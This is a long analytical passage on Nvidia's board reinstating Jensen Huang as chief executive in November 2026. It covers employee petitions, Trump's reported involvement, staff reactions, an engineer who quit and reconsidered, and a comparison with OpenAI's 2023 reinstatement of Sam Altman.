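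He had listed employees first among the people calling for his return. This was the first time he had publicly connected their campaign with his own willingness to come back. Until then, his supporters could not be sure that he wanted the job. Now the board could no longer treat his return as something only other people were asking for.

Huang had reason to cite the campaign, because being called back looked better than asking for his job back. He had also been considering a return before Tuesday. The Financial Times had reported on Sunday that he was discussing one with confidants, and that a member of his circle was trying to assemble a group of technology executives to support it. There is no evidence that this circle organised the employees, but its efforts mean that the "outpouring" he described was not entirely spontaneous, at least among executives.

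The open letter had about 180,000 signatures by then, but not all were genuine. Deutscher notes that Business Insider had found one from "Tim Cruise, Hollywood actor". Still, even a cautious estimate puts several thousand real employees on the list, which is enough to support what Huang wrote about them.

Jones, the chair, gave his refusal a few hours after the statement. Nvidia employees who followed both had now heard that Huang would come back if asked, but that the board would not ask him.

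### Kress's position

Kress held a company meeting the next day. She had scheduled it in her first email to staff as interim CEO, in which she called the situation "an extraordinarily difficult period", according to Kanchwala in *'An Extraordinarily Difficult Period'*. At the meeting she told employees that the existing strategy would continue, iNews24 reported, citing Bloomberg. This was sensible reassurance for people worried about their projects, but it could not satisfy those who wanted a different chief executive, which she had no power to give them.

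By 20 November, Kress's leadership was "under strain", according to a Hindustan Times headline. The newspaper linked this to the 10,000 self-described employees who wanted Huang back. It added that many at Nvidia still supported him despite his disgrace and the investigation. This is evidence more of loyalty to Huang than of dissatisfaction with Kress, since an engineer could think she was doing well and still prefer him.

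The strain is still easy to believe. She was doing two jobs, and as finance chief she had to deal with the regulator's reported inquiry into what Nvidia had told investors and with a quarterly filing that the company had said would be late. Jones had told the market that the board wanted a permanent chief executive "as quickly as possible", so her colleagues knew she might not be in charge for long. Her predecessor had also publicly offered to take over again. Executives in that situation have good reason to put off any decision he might reverse.

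Kahl blames the board for this, asking how Nvidia had become so identified with its founder that its directors seemed unable to offer investors a credible alternative. The criticism is fair on succession planning but a little hard on Kress, who had raised the growth forecast and steadied the share price within a week of taking over. The board had appointed her to keep the company running while it looked for someone else, and she did so. When the directors met on 22 November to discuss bringing Huang back, they excluded her and the other senior executives and told them only after the vote.

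## The reinstatement and how employees received it

On the evening of Sunday 22 November, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, less than a week after Jones had told investors that they did not intend to. Nvidia announced the decision the next morning, and hundreds of employees cheered Huang at headquarters that day. Others thought the board had made a serious mistake, and a few told reporters so.

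### The board's reasons

In Nvidia's press release, the directors wrote that they had met with Huang several times and were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". They had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made them confident that he posed no national security risk. Jones said Huang was the right person to lead the company and that his return was in the best interests of "our stockholders, employees, partners and customers".

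The release therefore presents employees as people who stand to benefit from the decision, but not as a reason for it. The directors did not mention the open letter, the Khalil letter or the danger of losing engineers. This is weak evidence about their motives, because a board that gives in to a petition has good reason not to admit it and encourage another. Huang was warmer, and thanked employees first, ahead of shareholders, industry leaders and partners, for their "extraordinary support".

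The word "candor" suggests that the directors' doubts were partly about what Huang had told people, which would fit Reuters' report that he had misled two executives about Alice Huang. The board did not explain what he had since said to satisfy it.

The open letter's organisers got most of what they had asked for, except a public explanation. They got much more of what they wanted than the engineer behind the suggestion-box post, who had wanted staff consulted first.

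### The conditions

The directors promised that their investigation into the reported foreign intelligence effort would "proceed to conclusion", and Huang agreed to cooperate. A new National Security and Export Control Committee, made up only of independent directors, would oversee trade compliance and security risks. It was hiring lawyers with national security experience, who would hire their own expert advisers. Nvidia also began looking for its first chief compliance officer, who would report to the board's governance committee.

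These are conditions only in a loose sense. The board had started the investigation and set up the committee before it decided to take Huang back, so the compliance officer was the main addition. The directors also did not say what they would do if the investigation went badly for him.

None of the measures dealt specifically with a chief executive's relationships with subordinates, although Jones had told investors that Huang left over his personal conduct. A compliance officer could take up such cases, and it helps that the officer would not report to Huang. But the release was mainly about spies and exports, and it offered little to an employee worried about favouritism.

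### Trump's role

Donald Trump decided late in the week of the earnings call to do whatever he could to get Huang his job back, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026). Trump's national security agencies had concerns about Huang's affair. Over the weekend, Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board to assure the directors that Huang was not facing criminal charges and was not a security risk.

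Trump also dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return, according to a Semafor report that Mollman recounts in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. Semafor relied on one person familiar with the matter. Trump also publicly called Huang's return the "best thing for the company and for the USA". *Trump calls on Nvidia board to rehire Jensen Huang after scandal* (Reynolds, 2026), which reported that statement, was online by about 8 p.m. on Sunday, California time. It isn't clear whether the directors had voted by then.

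On Monday President Trump took credit for Huang's reinstatement. *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying "I convinced" the board. *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia's board before Jensen Huang's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that Huang "did nothing wrong" and that the directors had asked for assurance on national security. According to *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026), he told CNBC that they got it, "at least with everything we know, and we know a lot".

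Huang told staff on Tuesday that it was "completely untrue" that Trump had pressured the board into reinstating him. Dina (2026), in *‘I made some terrible mistakes’*, reports that he credited the directors with having "gathered facts" and weighed the whole situation.

Both men had reasons to slant their accounts, since Trump likes credit and Huang had to lead people who might resent a boss chosen in Washington. The press release supports a position between the two. The directors asked whether they could trust Huang to lead and whether he was a security risk, and they relied on officials to answer the second question. As Mollman points out, the directors did not identify the officials or the information behind the assurance.

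It was also hard for the board to treat President Trump's view as neutral advice. Even without a threat, the directors could feel pressure because his administration writes the export rules that Nvidia must follow and its prosecutors were investigating Megaspeed.

Some directors may not have needed much persuading. The day after Jones ruled out a return, Haslam (2026) wrote in *Nvidia board faction angling for Jensen Huang return as CEO, report claims* that several directors were reportedly still pushing for one. If so, the board had been divided for most of the week before Sunday's unanimous vote, and Trump's assurances gave the reluctant directors a reason to change sides.

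### Investors and the share price

Nvidia's share price is the main evidence that investors wanted Huang back. By Friday 20 November, a fall in technology shares had erased the Nasdaq index's gains for the year, according to Tangermann. Nvidia's shares then rose 31 percent on Monday. The directors had watched the fall before they voted, but the rise came after the vote and cannot have caused it. When a reporter asked Trump whether the slide had been a factor in his own push, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term."

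Investors' faith in Huang himself probably explains only part of Monday's jump, because they also learned from the announcement that the government did not consider him a security risk and that the search for a successor was over. On Tuesday the shares fell 5.86 percent to $155.38, but Dina notes that AMD, a rival chipmaker, lost nearly 9 percent that day. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how investors took Huang's apology to staff. The views of prominent figures in the industry were clearer. Garfinkle (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s return is what Silicon Valley wanted*, writes that founders and other prominent people had hoped for his return all along.

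Employees are also investors. 1,000 Nvidia shares were worth about $126,000 on Friday, $165,000 on Monday and $155,000 on Tuesday, with the earlier values worked back from Tuesday's price. An engineer with 1,000 unvested shares had gained about $39,000 on paper by Monday and still had about three quarters of that gain on Tuesday. Even employees who disliked Huang had reason to be relieved on Monday, though the company was still worth almost $2 trillion less than at its October peak.

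### The welcome in Santa Clara

Huang returned to Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, California, on Monday. Landymore reports that hundreds of employees packed several levels of the building to applaud him and chant his name. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says He'll Be a 'Better CEO'* (2026), drawing on The Verge, describes a standing ovation.

Huang told the crowd he was "terribly sorry" for putting them "through all of this". As he spoke, a woman walked across the room and gave him a long hug while her colleagues cheered. He admitted to "some very terrible mistakes" and thanked staff for another opportunity. He then promised to be "a better CEO the second time around" (Stevenson, 2026, *Woman hugs Jensen Huang in emotional return to Nvidia*).

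The public saw all this in short clips on X. Stevenson and Landymore both linked to the journalist Yashar Ali's post of the hug. Neither named the person who filmed it, who was most likely an employee in the lobby with a phone. Nobody has publicly identified the woman either. Stevenson calls her an employee, and Landymore says she is "presumably" one.

The clips are good evidence that several hundred people were happy enough to leave their desks and cheer, but they show little about how everyone else felt. A crowd of 800 would be just under 2 percent of a workforce of 42,000, and many of the rest work in other cities or countries and could not have come at short notice.

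Employees with doubts had good reason to hide them in the lobby, as they did on LinkedIn, and quiet people are hard to notice in a phone video. People who post such clips also tend to choose the most emotional moments.

### Employees who did not want him back

In *Jensen Huang returns to applause from employees at Nvidia HQ*, Tom's Hardware covered the applause but also reported that some employees considered Huang's return "the worst outcome" (Freedman, 2026). Landymore traces the phrase to one anonymous engineer who spoke to Yahoo Finance. The engineer complained that staff had already suffered the consequences of Huang's departure and were "still saddled with working for a jerk".

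The engineer's argument is better than its tone suggests. A founder's exit does most of its damage at the start, when the shares fall and nobody knows who is in charge. By 22 November Nvidia had been through that, reported its results and raised its forecast. By bringing Huang back, it gave up the chance to find out whether it could manage without him. The engineer was less accurate about the money, because Huang's return recovered part of the loss.

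Other employees objected that Huang was getting special treatment. In comments that WIRED found on an internal platform, one wrote before the vote that the question was "what we are ready to forgive". Another wrote that if Huang came back, "I'm not doing any HR trainings ever again." The joke had a serious point, since Nvidia trains its staff to follow a code of conduct, and they had just learned that its chief executive had broken it. Kabas (2026) notes in *TRANSCRIPT* that by then the press had linked him to at least two subordinates.

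Jason Sequeira, an engineering leader at Nvidia, expressed doubts under his own name in a LinkedIn post the week before the reinstatement. He set out the argument that Huang's extraordinary contributions had earned him another chance, and the argument that exceptions for powerful leaders set "a dangerous precedent". "I don't have a clear answer," he wrote. He did not call for Huang to stay away, but few employees expressed even this much doubt in public.

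People outside the company made the same criticism more bluntly. KQED's *For Workplace Culture Champions, Jensen Huang's Return is 'Unfathomable'* reports that some advocates for diversity and inclusion in Silicon Valley took his reinstatement as a message that only money matters. The share price makes that hard to dismiss, though the directors would presumably answer that protecting shareholders' money is a large part of their job.

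WIRED acknowledged that it was hard to tell how common opposition was among staff. The Blind survey of 232 employees doesn't help, because they answered before Huang resigned. The 10,000 self-described employees in the Hindustan Times headline were Huang's supporters, and there was no matching count of opponents. A random sample of 400 employees would have measured opposition to within about five percentage points. The board could have commissioned one in a few days, and the suggestion-box post had asked for something like it, but the directors mentioned no survey when they explained their decision.

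### The New York Times account of his temper

The engineer who called Huang a jerk was speaking just after the New York Times published a long account of how he treated people, on Friday 20 November, two days before the vote. *Jensen Huang Was Reportedly Fixated on Humiliation* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises the account. According to the newspaper, Huang yelled at one executive that he should have been aborted, and threatened to tear off another employee's arms and beat the employee to death with them. Some insiders said he walked around a room telling people he would kill them, then stopped in front of an employee in his seventies and told him that everyone hoped he would just die.

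Huang sometimes defended such treatment as a necessary part of working at Nvidia, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Called Public Humiliation a ‘Rite of Passage’ For Employees* (Maxwell, 2026). The Times traced the behaviour back over decades. In 2005 Michael Winston, a human resources executive, filed a formal complaint against Nvidia with California's fair employment department.

The account also includes criticism of Nvidia's flat structure. Huang preferred speaking to groups over one-to-one meetings and presented this as transparency, but some employees saw it as a power play. He could berate managers in front of their own staff, and anyone who wanted to confront him had to do so in front of others.

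The accounts warrant some caution because most of the sources were anonymous and reporters were looking for critical stories about a man who had just lost his job. But his absence also made it safer to talk, because for eleven days people who had feared him for years had reason to think he was gone. The range of incidents and the old complaint make it unlikely that former colleagues invented the pattern during the scandal, even if they misremembered some of the wording.

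The petition doesn't refute the account either, because an employee could fear Huang's temper, admire his judgement and still sign it. According to Aristegui Noticias' *Jensen Huang impuso cultura de humillación y abusos en Nvidia*, former colleagues described a mixture of veneration and fear, and some Nvidia sources compared their attachment to Stockholm syndrome, in which captives grow attached to their captors. That comparison goes too far for well-paid engineers who could leave.

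Nvidia declined to comment on the Times account, Aristegui Noticias reports. Three days after the account appeared, the directors issued a press release that did not address it and said they were satisfied with Huang's ability to lead.

### The company meeting of 24 November

Huang held an hour-long company-wide meeting on Tuesday and took no questions. Kabas, an independent journalist, obtained the audio and published a transcript. When Huang called it the hardest company meeting he had ever done, someone in the audience shouted "I love you!" He asked for a round of applause for Kress and another for the executive team. He then apologised for hurting his family and his colleagues, and said he was spending an hour and a half a day in therapy.

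Huang was more direct about the resignation than the board had been. He said he had violated the code of conduct, much of which he had helped write, and told staff, "It is the reason why I submitted my resignation." He called resigning the appropriate thing to do and added, "I would have asked that of you." He explained his return by saying that the company always weighs the facts and circumstances of a violation, and that it does the same for employees.

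Sceptical employees had reason to doubt the last part. An engineer who resigned over the same conduct could not expect ten directors to reconsider the case within eleven days, or the president to call on their behalf. The principle is reasonable, but Huang did not tell employees which circumstances had counted in his favour, and they could not ask him.

He also gave what was at best a partial answer to the accounts of his temper. Kabas later quoted him as telling staff, "The intensity I bring elevates everybody else. But I can go too far." Vesti's *Глава Nvidia извинился перед сотрудниками* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of the Times report on the meeting, describes him as rejecting the accusations of cruelty. The two accounts are consistent if he was admitting to excess but denying abuse.

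The most useful change Huang offered was in oversight. Human resources would now send the board feedback on him every month, and he planned monthly feedback sessions with employees, according to Dina. The reports to the board could matter more, because they give directors information that does not come from Huang. But they depend on whether people who are afraid of him will tell human resources the truth, and human resources staff still work for a company he runs.

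He conceded less about how Nvidia is organised. He defended having 60 direct reports and told staff that he did not believe in succession planning, which was strange because they had just spent eleven days under an interim CEO for lack of a ready successor. Umoh, in *The career dilemma facing Nvidia’s executive bench after Jensen Huang’s return*, asks whether his lieutenants will now stay. Khalil had warned that valuable people might leave if Huang did not come back, but anyone who hoped to run Nvidia one day now had a reason to look elsewhere. Dai, who had quit over the resignation, was having second thoughts, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia engineer who quit over Jensen Huang's departure*.

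### Staff opinion in the following week

Employees greeted Monday's news on an internal chat channel called "STONKS", internet slang for stocks. They posted AI-generated pictures of Huang as the wizard Gandalf and as a muscleman in his leather jacket, above the words "I'M BACK". The jokes were at least partly about the share price.

The mood was different among the three current employees and one former employee whom Kabas interviewed for her 1 December article. The current employees asked for pseudonyms because they feared reprisals. Four people who agreed to speak to a critical journalist are not a representative sample of the workforce, but they were not habitual complainers. "Eddie", a software engineer with more than a decade at Nvidia, had "loved, loved, loved" working there. "Sandy", an engineer for 18 years, credited Huang with generous health benefits, including support for adoption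 and fertility treatment. Julie Shapiro, who left in late 2025 after eight years, had once told Huang that she used to think every chief executive treated employees as "work output devices", but that he had seemed to care about his.

They were disappointed because they had believed in Huang. "Alex", an engineer at Nvidia for nearly a decade, had noticed "a weird amount of reverence" early on. Another employee would have admitted before the scandal that there was some cult of personality around Huang, but had not expected him "to be this bulletproof".

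## The engineer who quit and then reconsidered

Shiqin "Darrell" Dai is the only Nvidia employee the press named as having resigned over Huang's exit. He announced his decision on 15 November, had left by 21 November, and admitted on 23 November, the day of the reinstatement, that he might have been hasty. News outlets in at least five countries covered him, and many gave a simpler account of his reasons than he did.

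### His work before Nvidia

Dai had worked at Nvidia for only about a year. Shrivastav (2026), in *Who Is Darrell Dai?*, reports that he joined as a senior research engineer in November 2025. The Org, a website that publishes company organisation charts, lists him under the same title in Nvidia's robotics group. He was based at the company's research centre in Shanghai, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), in *黄仁勋重返英伟达，为他离职的工程师能回去吗？*

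He came from two Chinese robotics start-ups. He spent the first half of 2024 at LimX Dynamics and then became a founding engineer at EngineAI. There he worked on robot learning, which means training robots to walk or handle objects instead of programming each movement by hand. He had studied actuarial science at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, mathematics and statistics at Purdue, and computer engineering with a focus on AI at Duke.

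With that background he could probably have found another robotics job fairly easily, so resigning was less risky for him than for many colleagues. But if Nvidia granted him shares on the common four-year schedule, he gave up about three quarters of them by leaving after one year.

### The post of 15 November

Dai published his reasons on X on the morning of 15 November in Shanghai, when it was still the 14th in California, which probably explains why reports give both dates. Tom's Hardware noted that he went well beyond a generic message of support for Huang.

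Dai began with Huang's technical judgement, praising his "willingness to invest in a future that was not yet obvious". His main example was CUDA, the platform that lets programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips for general computing. Nvidia released it in 2007, about five years before researchers showed how well such chips could train neural networks. According to *英伟达机器人学习工程师戴士钦宣布辞职* (IThome, 2026), Dai argued that Huang's early investments in CUDA and AI had produced the infrastructure the whole AI industry now runs on.

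Dai saw the same foresight in robotics, where he worked and where Nvidia was funding research, sharing open-source tools and building computers for machines that act in the physical world. Robotics brings in a small share of Nvidia's revenue, and a new chief executive under pressure from investors might have less patience with it. Dai had not been at Nvidia in the early years of CUDA, but he had spent his short career in robotics, which Huang was backing before it made much money.

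He valued the engineering culture even more, including the freedom to take risks and the "Top 5" emails to Huang.

He then turned to how the company had handled the resignation. Employees had to accept the loss of their leader without an adequate explanation, and he could not tell what it would mean for Nvidia's direction, culture or staff. He argued that a great company depends on its governance and staff as well as its leaders, and that employees need to trust it and feel that they belong. Huang's vision and the culture he had shaped were important reasons Dai had wanted to stay, so with Huang gone, Dai decided to leave too.

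According to 凤凰网, Dai said he did not know all the facts behind the allegations and would not judge them before the investigation ended. He added that admiring Huang did not mean exempting him from scrutiny. His position was closer to that of the engineer behind the suggestion-box post than to that of the open letter's organisers, who wanted Huang back at work during the investigation. None of the detailed accounts of Dai's post includes a request for the board to reinstate Huang.

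If Dai wanted to wait for the investigation before judging Huang, he could also have waited a little before judging the board, which had been silent for only three days and may have had legal reasons not to speak. He could reply that he was judging how Nvidia treated its staff, which he had already seen for himself. That is a fair answer, but it is a better reason to complain than to resign immediately.

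### Loyalty in the headlines

Many outlets presented the resignation as an act of loyalty. *Kỹ sư cao cấp nghỉ việc ủng hộ ông Jensen Huang* (Tâm Dương, 2026), in the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ, described a senior engineer who had quit to support Huang. Hindustan Times' *China-based Nvidia engineer quits after Jensen Huang’s exit* (2026) put "So disappointing" in its headline, but its summary more carefully stated only that the engineer "claims to have resigned".

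The Polish games site GRYOnline.pl came closer to his argument. The headline of its article, *„Postanowiłem odejść z NVIDII”*, described an engineer who did not want to work for a company that had not told him why Huang left. Tom's Hardware also led with the lack of transparency.

Loyalty to Huang only partly explains why Dai quit. According to TechSpot, Dai wrote that Huang's departure had prompted his own. Reports differ on what had disappointed him. IThome's paraphrase mentions the sudden departure, while TechSpot's mentions how Nvidia handled the situation. He probably meant both. But Dai also wrote that Huang should face scrutiny, which the headlines left out, and someone acting from loyalty alone would have had little reason to add that.

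### The farewell and the second thoughts

Dai posted again on 21 November to say goodbye, and the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (2026) summarises the post in *黃仁勳回歸Nvidia 上海工程師辭職後感後悔*. He wrote that he had returned his equipment, handed in his access card and signed the exit papers, all so fast that it felt somewhat unreal. Nvidia closed his internal account at noon on his last day, earlier than he expected, so he could not send his handover notes.

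Companies often cut off departing staff quickly, so this is not evidence that Nvidia resented him. His timing was unlucky, because the directors voted to reinstate Huang the next day.

On Monday 23 November, Dai welcomed Huang back. He wrote that he "may have moved too quickly" and did not want to "rush into another major decision", so he planned to rest and reflect first. He said he was "open to exploring the possibility of returning" (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia engineer who quit over Jensen Huang's exit*). He also posted the message on LinkedIn.

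Dai said, in cautious wording, that he regretted how quickly he had decided to quit. He did not ask for his job back or withdraw his criticism of how Nvidia had treated its staff, so he admitted less than some of the coverage suggested.

### Whether Huang's return met his complaint

Dai had objected to losing a leader he admired, to not knowing where the company was going, and to the lack of a proper explanation for Huang's departure. The reinstatement resolved the first objection and most of the second, since Huang was unlikely to abandon his own strategy, but it did much less to resolve the third.

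Employees had a partial explanation for Huang's resignation before Dai posted his farewell. On 17 November, Jones told investors that Huang had broken the code of conduct. The same day, Huang admitted to "serious mistakes in my personal life" in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says He'd Be 'Honored' to Return As Nvidia CEO* (2026). Dai still left, and he changed his mind only after the board announced Huang's return in a press release that added almost nothing about why Huang had resigned.

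This suggests that Dai cared more about having Huang back than about getting an explanation. The evidence is limited, because Dai had already resigned publicly by 17 November, and it would have been awkward to reverse that over half a sentence on an investor call. But if transparency had been his main condition, he would have had little reason to reconsider on 23 November.

Huang was more direct at the company meeting the next day, telling employees that he had resigned because he violated the code. Dai no longer worked at Nvidia by then. The board has still not explained why conduct serious enough for it to accept Huang's resignation on 11 November no longer ruled him out on 22 November. Dai had wanted to wait for the result of the investigation, which was still unfinished.

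Nvidia announced further changes on 30 November, shortly before Huang was due to face Congress. According to *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026), a new vice president for global intelligence and national security will lead a team that assesses the risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers. That executive and the chief security officer will both report to Huang.

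Nvidia is still recruiting the chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board. In the press release of 23 November, the directors had mentioned reporting only to the board's governance committee. The change matters to employees because the officer who may have to enforce the code of conduct will now report partly to the man who broke it. The new measures may reassure Congress about where Nvidia's chips go, but they do not give staff the explanation Dai asked for.

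### Reactions to Dai and Nvidia's silence

Dai's change of mind drew some teasing. TechSpot opened its article with the word "Facepalm" and advised readers never to act too hastily, but reported that most of the comments it saw were on his side. The commenters argued that Nvidia would be hypocritical to refuse him, since he had left in support of Huang.

They have a point. Huang also resigned and was back within eleven days, and Dai, unlike Huang, had not broken any rule. Taking back one research engineer would cost Nvidia little. But Nvidia does not owe a job to everyone who resigns and regrets it. Rehiring people because they had left for Huang's sake would reward allegiance to the chief executive, and employees who thought the board was right to let Huang go would notice. Nvidia could avoid this problem by considering Dai on his merits as a roboticist, as it would any other former employee.

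As of 24 November, Nvidia had not announced any plan to rehire people who had left over the resignation, Yicai reported, and there was no public sign that Dai had received an offer. A person inside the company told Yicai they had not heard of such a plan. Two days later, his rehiring was still a question in Tâm Dương's headline. By early December, no outlet had reported that he was back at Nvidia. The two sides may have talked privately, and Dai had said he wanted to take his time.

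### One resignation and the risk of many

Dai received so much attention partly because he was easy to write about. He used his own name, explained himself at length in English, and posted three days after Huang left, when reporters were looking for signs of an exodus. Most people who quit a job do none of this. The same outlets then covered his second thoughts, with Hindustan Times' *Nvidia employee who quit over Jensen Huang’s exit* (2026) and several other articles appearing on 24 November. A reader who saw several of these headlines could easily have thought they were about different engineers.

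It is possible to estimate roughly how many less visible resignations could lie behind one public case. Suppose that *N* people quit over Huang and that each had a probability *q* of saying so publicly and being noticed by the press. The chance of seeing no more than one such case is:

(1 − *q*)^*N* + *Nq*(1 − *q*)^(*N* − 1)

If one leaver in ten would have gone public, this chance falls below 5 percent once *N* reaches 46. If only one in a hundred would have, *N* must reach about 470, or 1.1 percent of a workforce of 42,000. One in a hundred is probably too low, given how eagerly the press was looking for people who had quit. Under either assumption, a mass departure had not begun by the time Huang returned, although this estimate leaves out people who were still looking for another job.

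By 24 November, the Stand with Jensen campaign claimed that more than 10,000 Nvidia employees, over 24 percent of the workforce, had signed its open letter, according to a Business Insider report summarised by 凤凰网. This confirms that the 10,000 "employees" in the earlier Hindustan Times headline came from the letter. Even if half of the signatures were false, about 5,000 employees signed for every one known to have resigned.

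Nvidia's management nevertheless took the danger seriously. Kress told analysts on 17 November that keeping the workforce stable was perhaps management's most important task, Yicai reported. At the company meeting the next day, she announced that Nvidia would raise salaries and grant extra shares in December, months before its usual spring pay review. That gave anyone thinking of leaving a good reason to stay at least a few more weeks. The raises and shares may also have been meant to make up for the fall in the share price, so they do not prove that she expected many employees to leave.

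A person who had just received a job offer from Nvidia told Yicai that confidence inside the company had fallen, that interns felt less sure of getting permanent jobs, and that some employees had reportedly begun sending out their CVs. This account is second-hand, as the person had not started work there. They turned the offer down two hours before Nvidia announced Huang's return, but said they were mainly choosing between two jobs and that Huang's presence was not the deciding factor.

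Analysts cited by Yicai attribute Nvidia's historically low staff turnover largely to employees' identification with Huang and his engineering culture, and they warn that a change at the top could lead key people to leave. Dai's reasons fit that description. But he was a recent hire in robotics, and the people Khalil called irreplaceable were more likely to be veterans who knew Nvidia's chips in detail. They would have had more to lose by leaving and more influence if they stayed. Those who waited until 23 November kept their jobs and unvested shares, and Huang was back.

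## Comparison with the OpenAI staff revolt of 2023

Dai left alone, whereas three years earlier nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave together unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired. The board agreed within five days. Journalists began comparing Huang's case with Altman's the day after Huang resigned, but they drew quite different lessons from the comparison.

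### Who compared the two cases

Wright (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Nvidia Employees Are Pushing for a Sam Altman 2.0*, published by the technology site Gizmodo on 13 November. Wright thought Nvidia's employees could force the board to reverse itself, as OpenAI's had, if the backlash reached the level of 2023, but did not consider this particularly likely. He also saw an important difference, since OpenAI's directors had objected, at least officially, to how Altman led the company, while Huang's troubles came from his personal life.

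Wright's condition turned out to be unnecessary. Nvidia's board reversed itself although the staff campaign never came near the scale of OpenAI's.

Whitehead and Nash (2026) contrasted Nvidia with OpenAI in *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*. They argued that Altman's quick return and the later exit of several independent directors showed how much leverage the people running AI companies already had. Nvidia seemed healthier to them because it has a single class of shares and Huang held less than 4 percent of the votes, so an independent board could hold him to account. His small shareholding had allowed the directors to part with him, but it did not stop them from reinstating him a week after the paper appeared on 16 November.

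Altman avoided taking sides. *Sam Altman (Who Knows a Thing or Two About Getting Fired)* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes his reply to a question about Huang's return at an event held by the news site Semafor on 16 November: "I don't think I know enough to answer that question". *Sam Altman says AI industry will be 'fine' without Jensen Huang* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that he drew a parallel as he declined. He had reason to be tactful, because OpenAI depends on Nvidia's chips and would have to deal with whoever ran the company. *‘Heroes have flaws’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said people still trusted Nvidia's guarantees.

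Altman expressed "personal strong empathy" for Huang, which Steinhorn (2026), in *Sam Altman Reveals Secret “Empathy”*, interpreted as one powerful man's sympathy for another. Steinhorn agreed that Huang's experience echoed Altman's, but meant this as a criticism of both. In Steinhorn's reading, the two cases are alike because technology leaders excuse each other's conduct and defend the systems that give them power. This comparison concerns the two men and their peers, and doesn't depend on what employees did.

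Other supporters of Huang cited different precedents. Wright reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman compared the resignation to Steve Jobs's exit from Apple in 1985. Jobs stayed away for 12 years, so his case is little help in understanding how employees might reverse a board's decision in a week.

### The five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI had about 770 employees and an unusual structure, in which the board of a nonprofit controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November, four of its six directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work, but gave no examples. Brockman and several senior researchers resigned that day.

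The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Talks about Altman's return continued over the weekend but failed. On Sunday evening the directors replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. A few hours later Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power.

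The OpenAI staff letter appeared on Monday morning. Its signatories wrote that the way the directors had removed Altman had undermined the company and its mission. They demanded that all the directors resign after appointing two new independent members, and that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for the new Microsoft team, and would do so "imminently". They said Microsoft had assured them of a place for every OpenAI employee. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, then publicly promised to match their pay.

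About 500 people had signed the letter when the press first saw it, and the total soon passed 700, more than 90 percent of the staff. Murati signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a co-founder, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier and now said he regretted it.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who had voted against him, left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he accepted an outside investigation. Brockman returned as president. Wright notes that Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI the following year.

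Microsoft and other investors had also been pressing the board for Altman's return since Friday, and the directors were negotiating with him before any employees signed the letter. Those talks collapsed on Sunday night. Within two days of the letter, they had succeeded and most of the directors had agreed to leave, a change that is hard to explain without the pressure from staff.

### What later accounts revealed

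OpenAI's employees knew very little about why the board had removed Altman when they signed their letter. The law firm WilmerHale finished its outside investigation in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, but that his conduct did not require his removal. It did not attribute the board's decision to worries about product safety or the company's finances. Altman then rejoined the board.

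Toner gave her side in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of his evidence came from Murati, who later signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

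These accounts come from people who lost, and Altman's supporters dispute them, but the accounts show that the directors had a fuller case than the single phrase they published. If the directors had set out that case on the Friday, some employees might have hesitated to sign. Sutskever testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly about the decision either way, which suggests the board had not prepared to persuade them.

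Later reporting also suggests that the staff were less united than they appeared. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that longtime employees with large financial stakes had urged colleagues to sign, that some people felt pressured, and that few wanted to work at Microsoft. Toner said that staff had been given a choice between Altman's return and the company's destruction, and that some feared retaliation if they didn't support him.

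OpenAI's signature rate above 90 percent does not mean that more than 90 percent of employees would have left, or even that all the signers wanted Altman back, since a missing name is easy to notice in an office of 770 people. Nvidia's petition probably put less pressure on individuals, because nobody could easily tell which of 42,000 colleagues had not signed it.

### The two cases side by side

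| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the chief executive left | The board fired him | He resigned, reportedly as the company prepared to fire him |
| Staff who signed | More than 90% | Roughly 10 to 25%, by estimate |
| Checking the signatures | Feasible against a staff list of 770 | Organisers did not verify employers |
| Threat in the letter | Signatories might leave for Microsoft | None |
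| Offer from another employer | Microsoft promised jobs for all | No known offer to staff as a group |
| Employees' financial stake | Shares in a private company, with a large sale planned | Shares in a listed company, many not yet received |
| Main duty of the board | The nonprofit's mission | The corporation and its stockholders |
| Directors afterwards | Three of the four who removed him left | The same directors reinstated him |
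| Time until return | Five days | 11 days |

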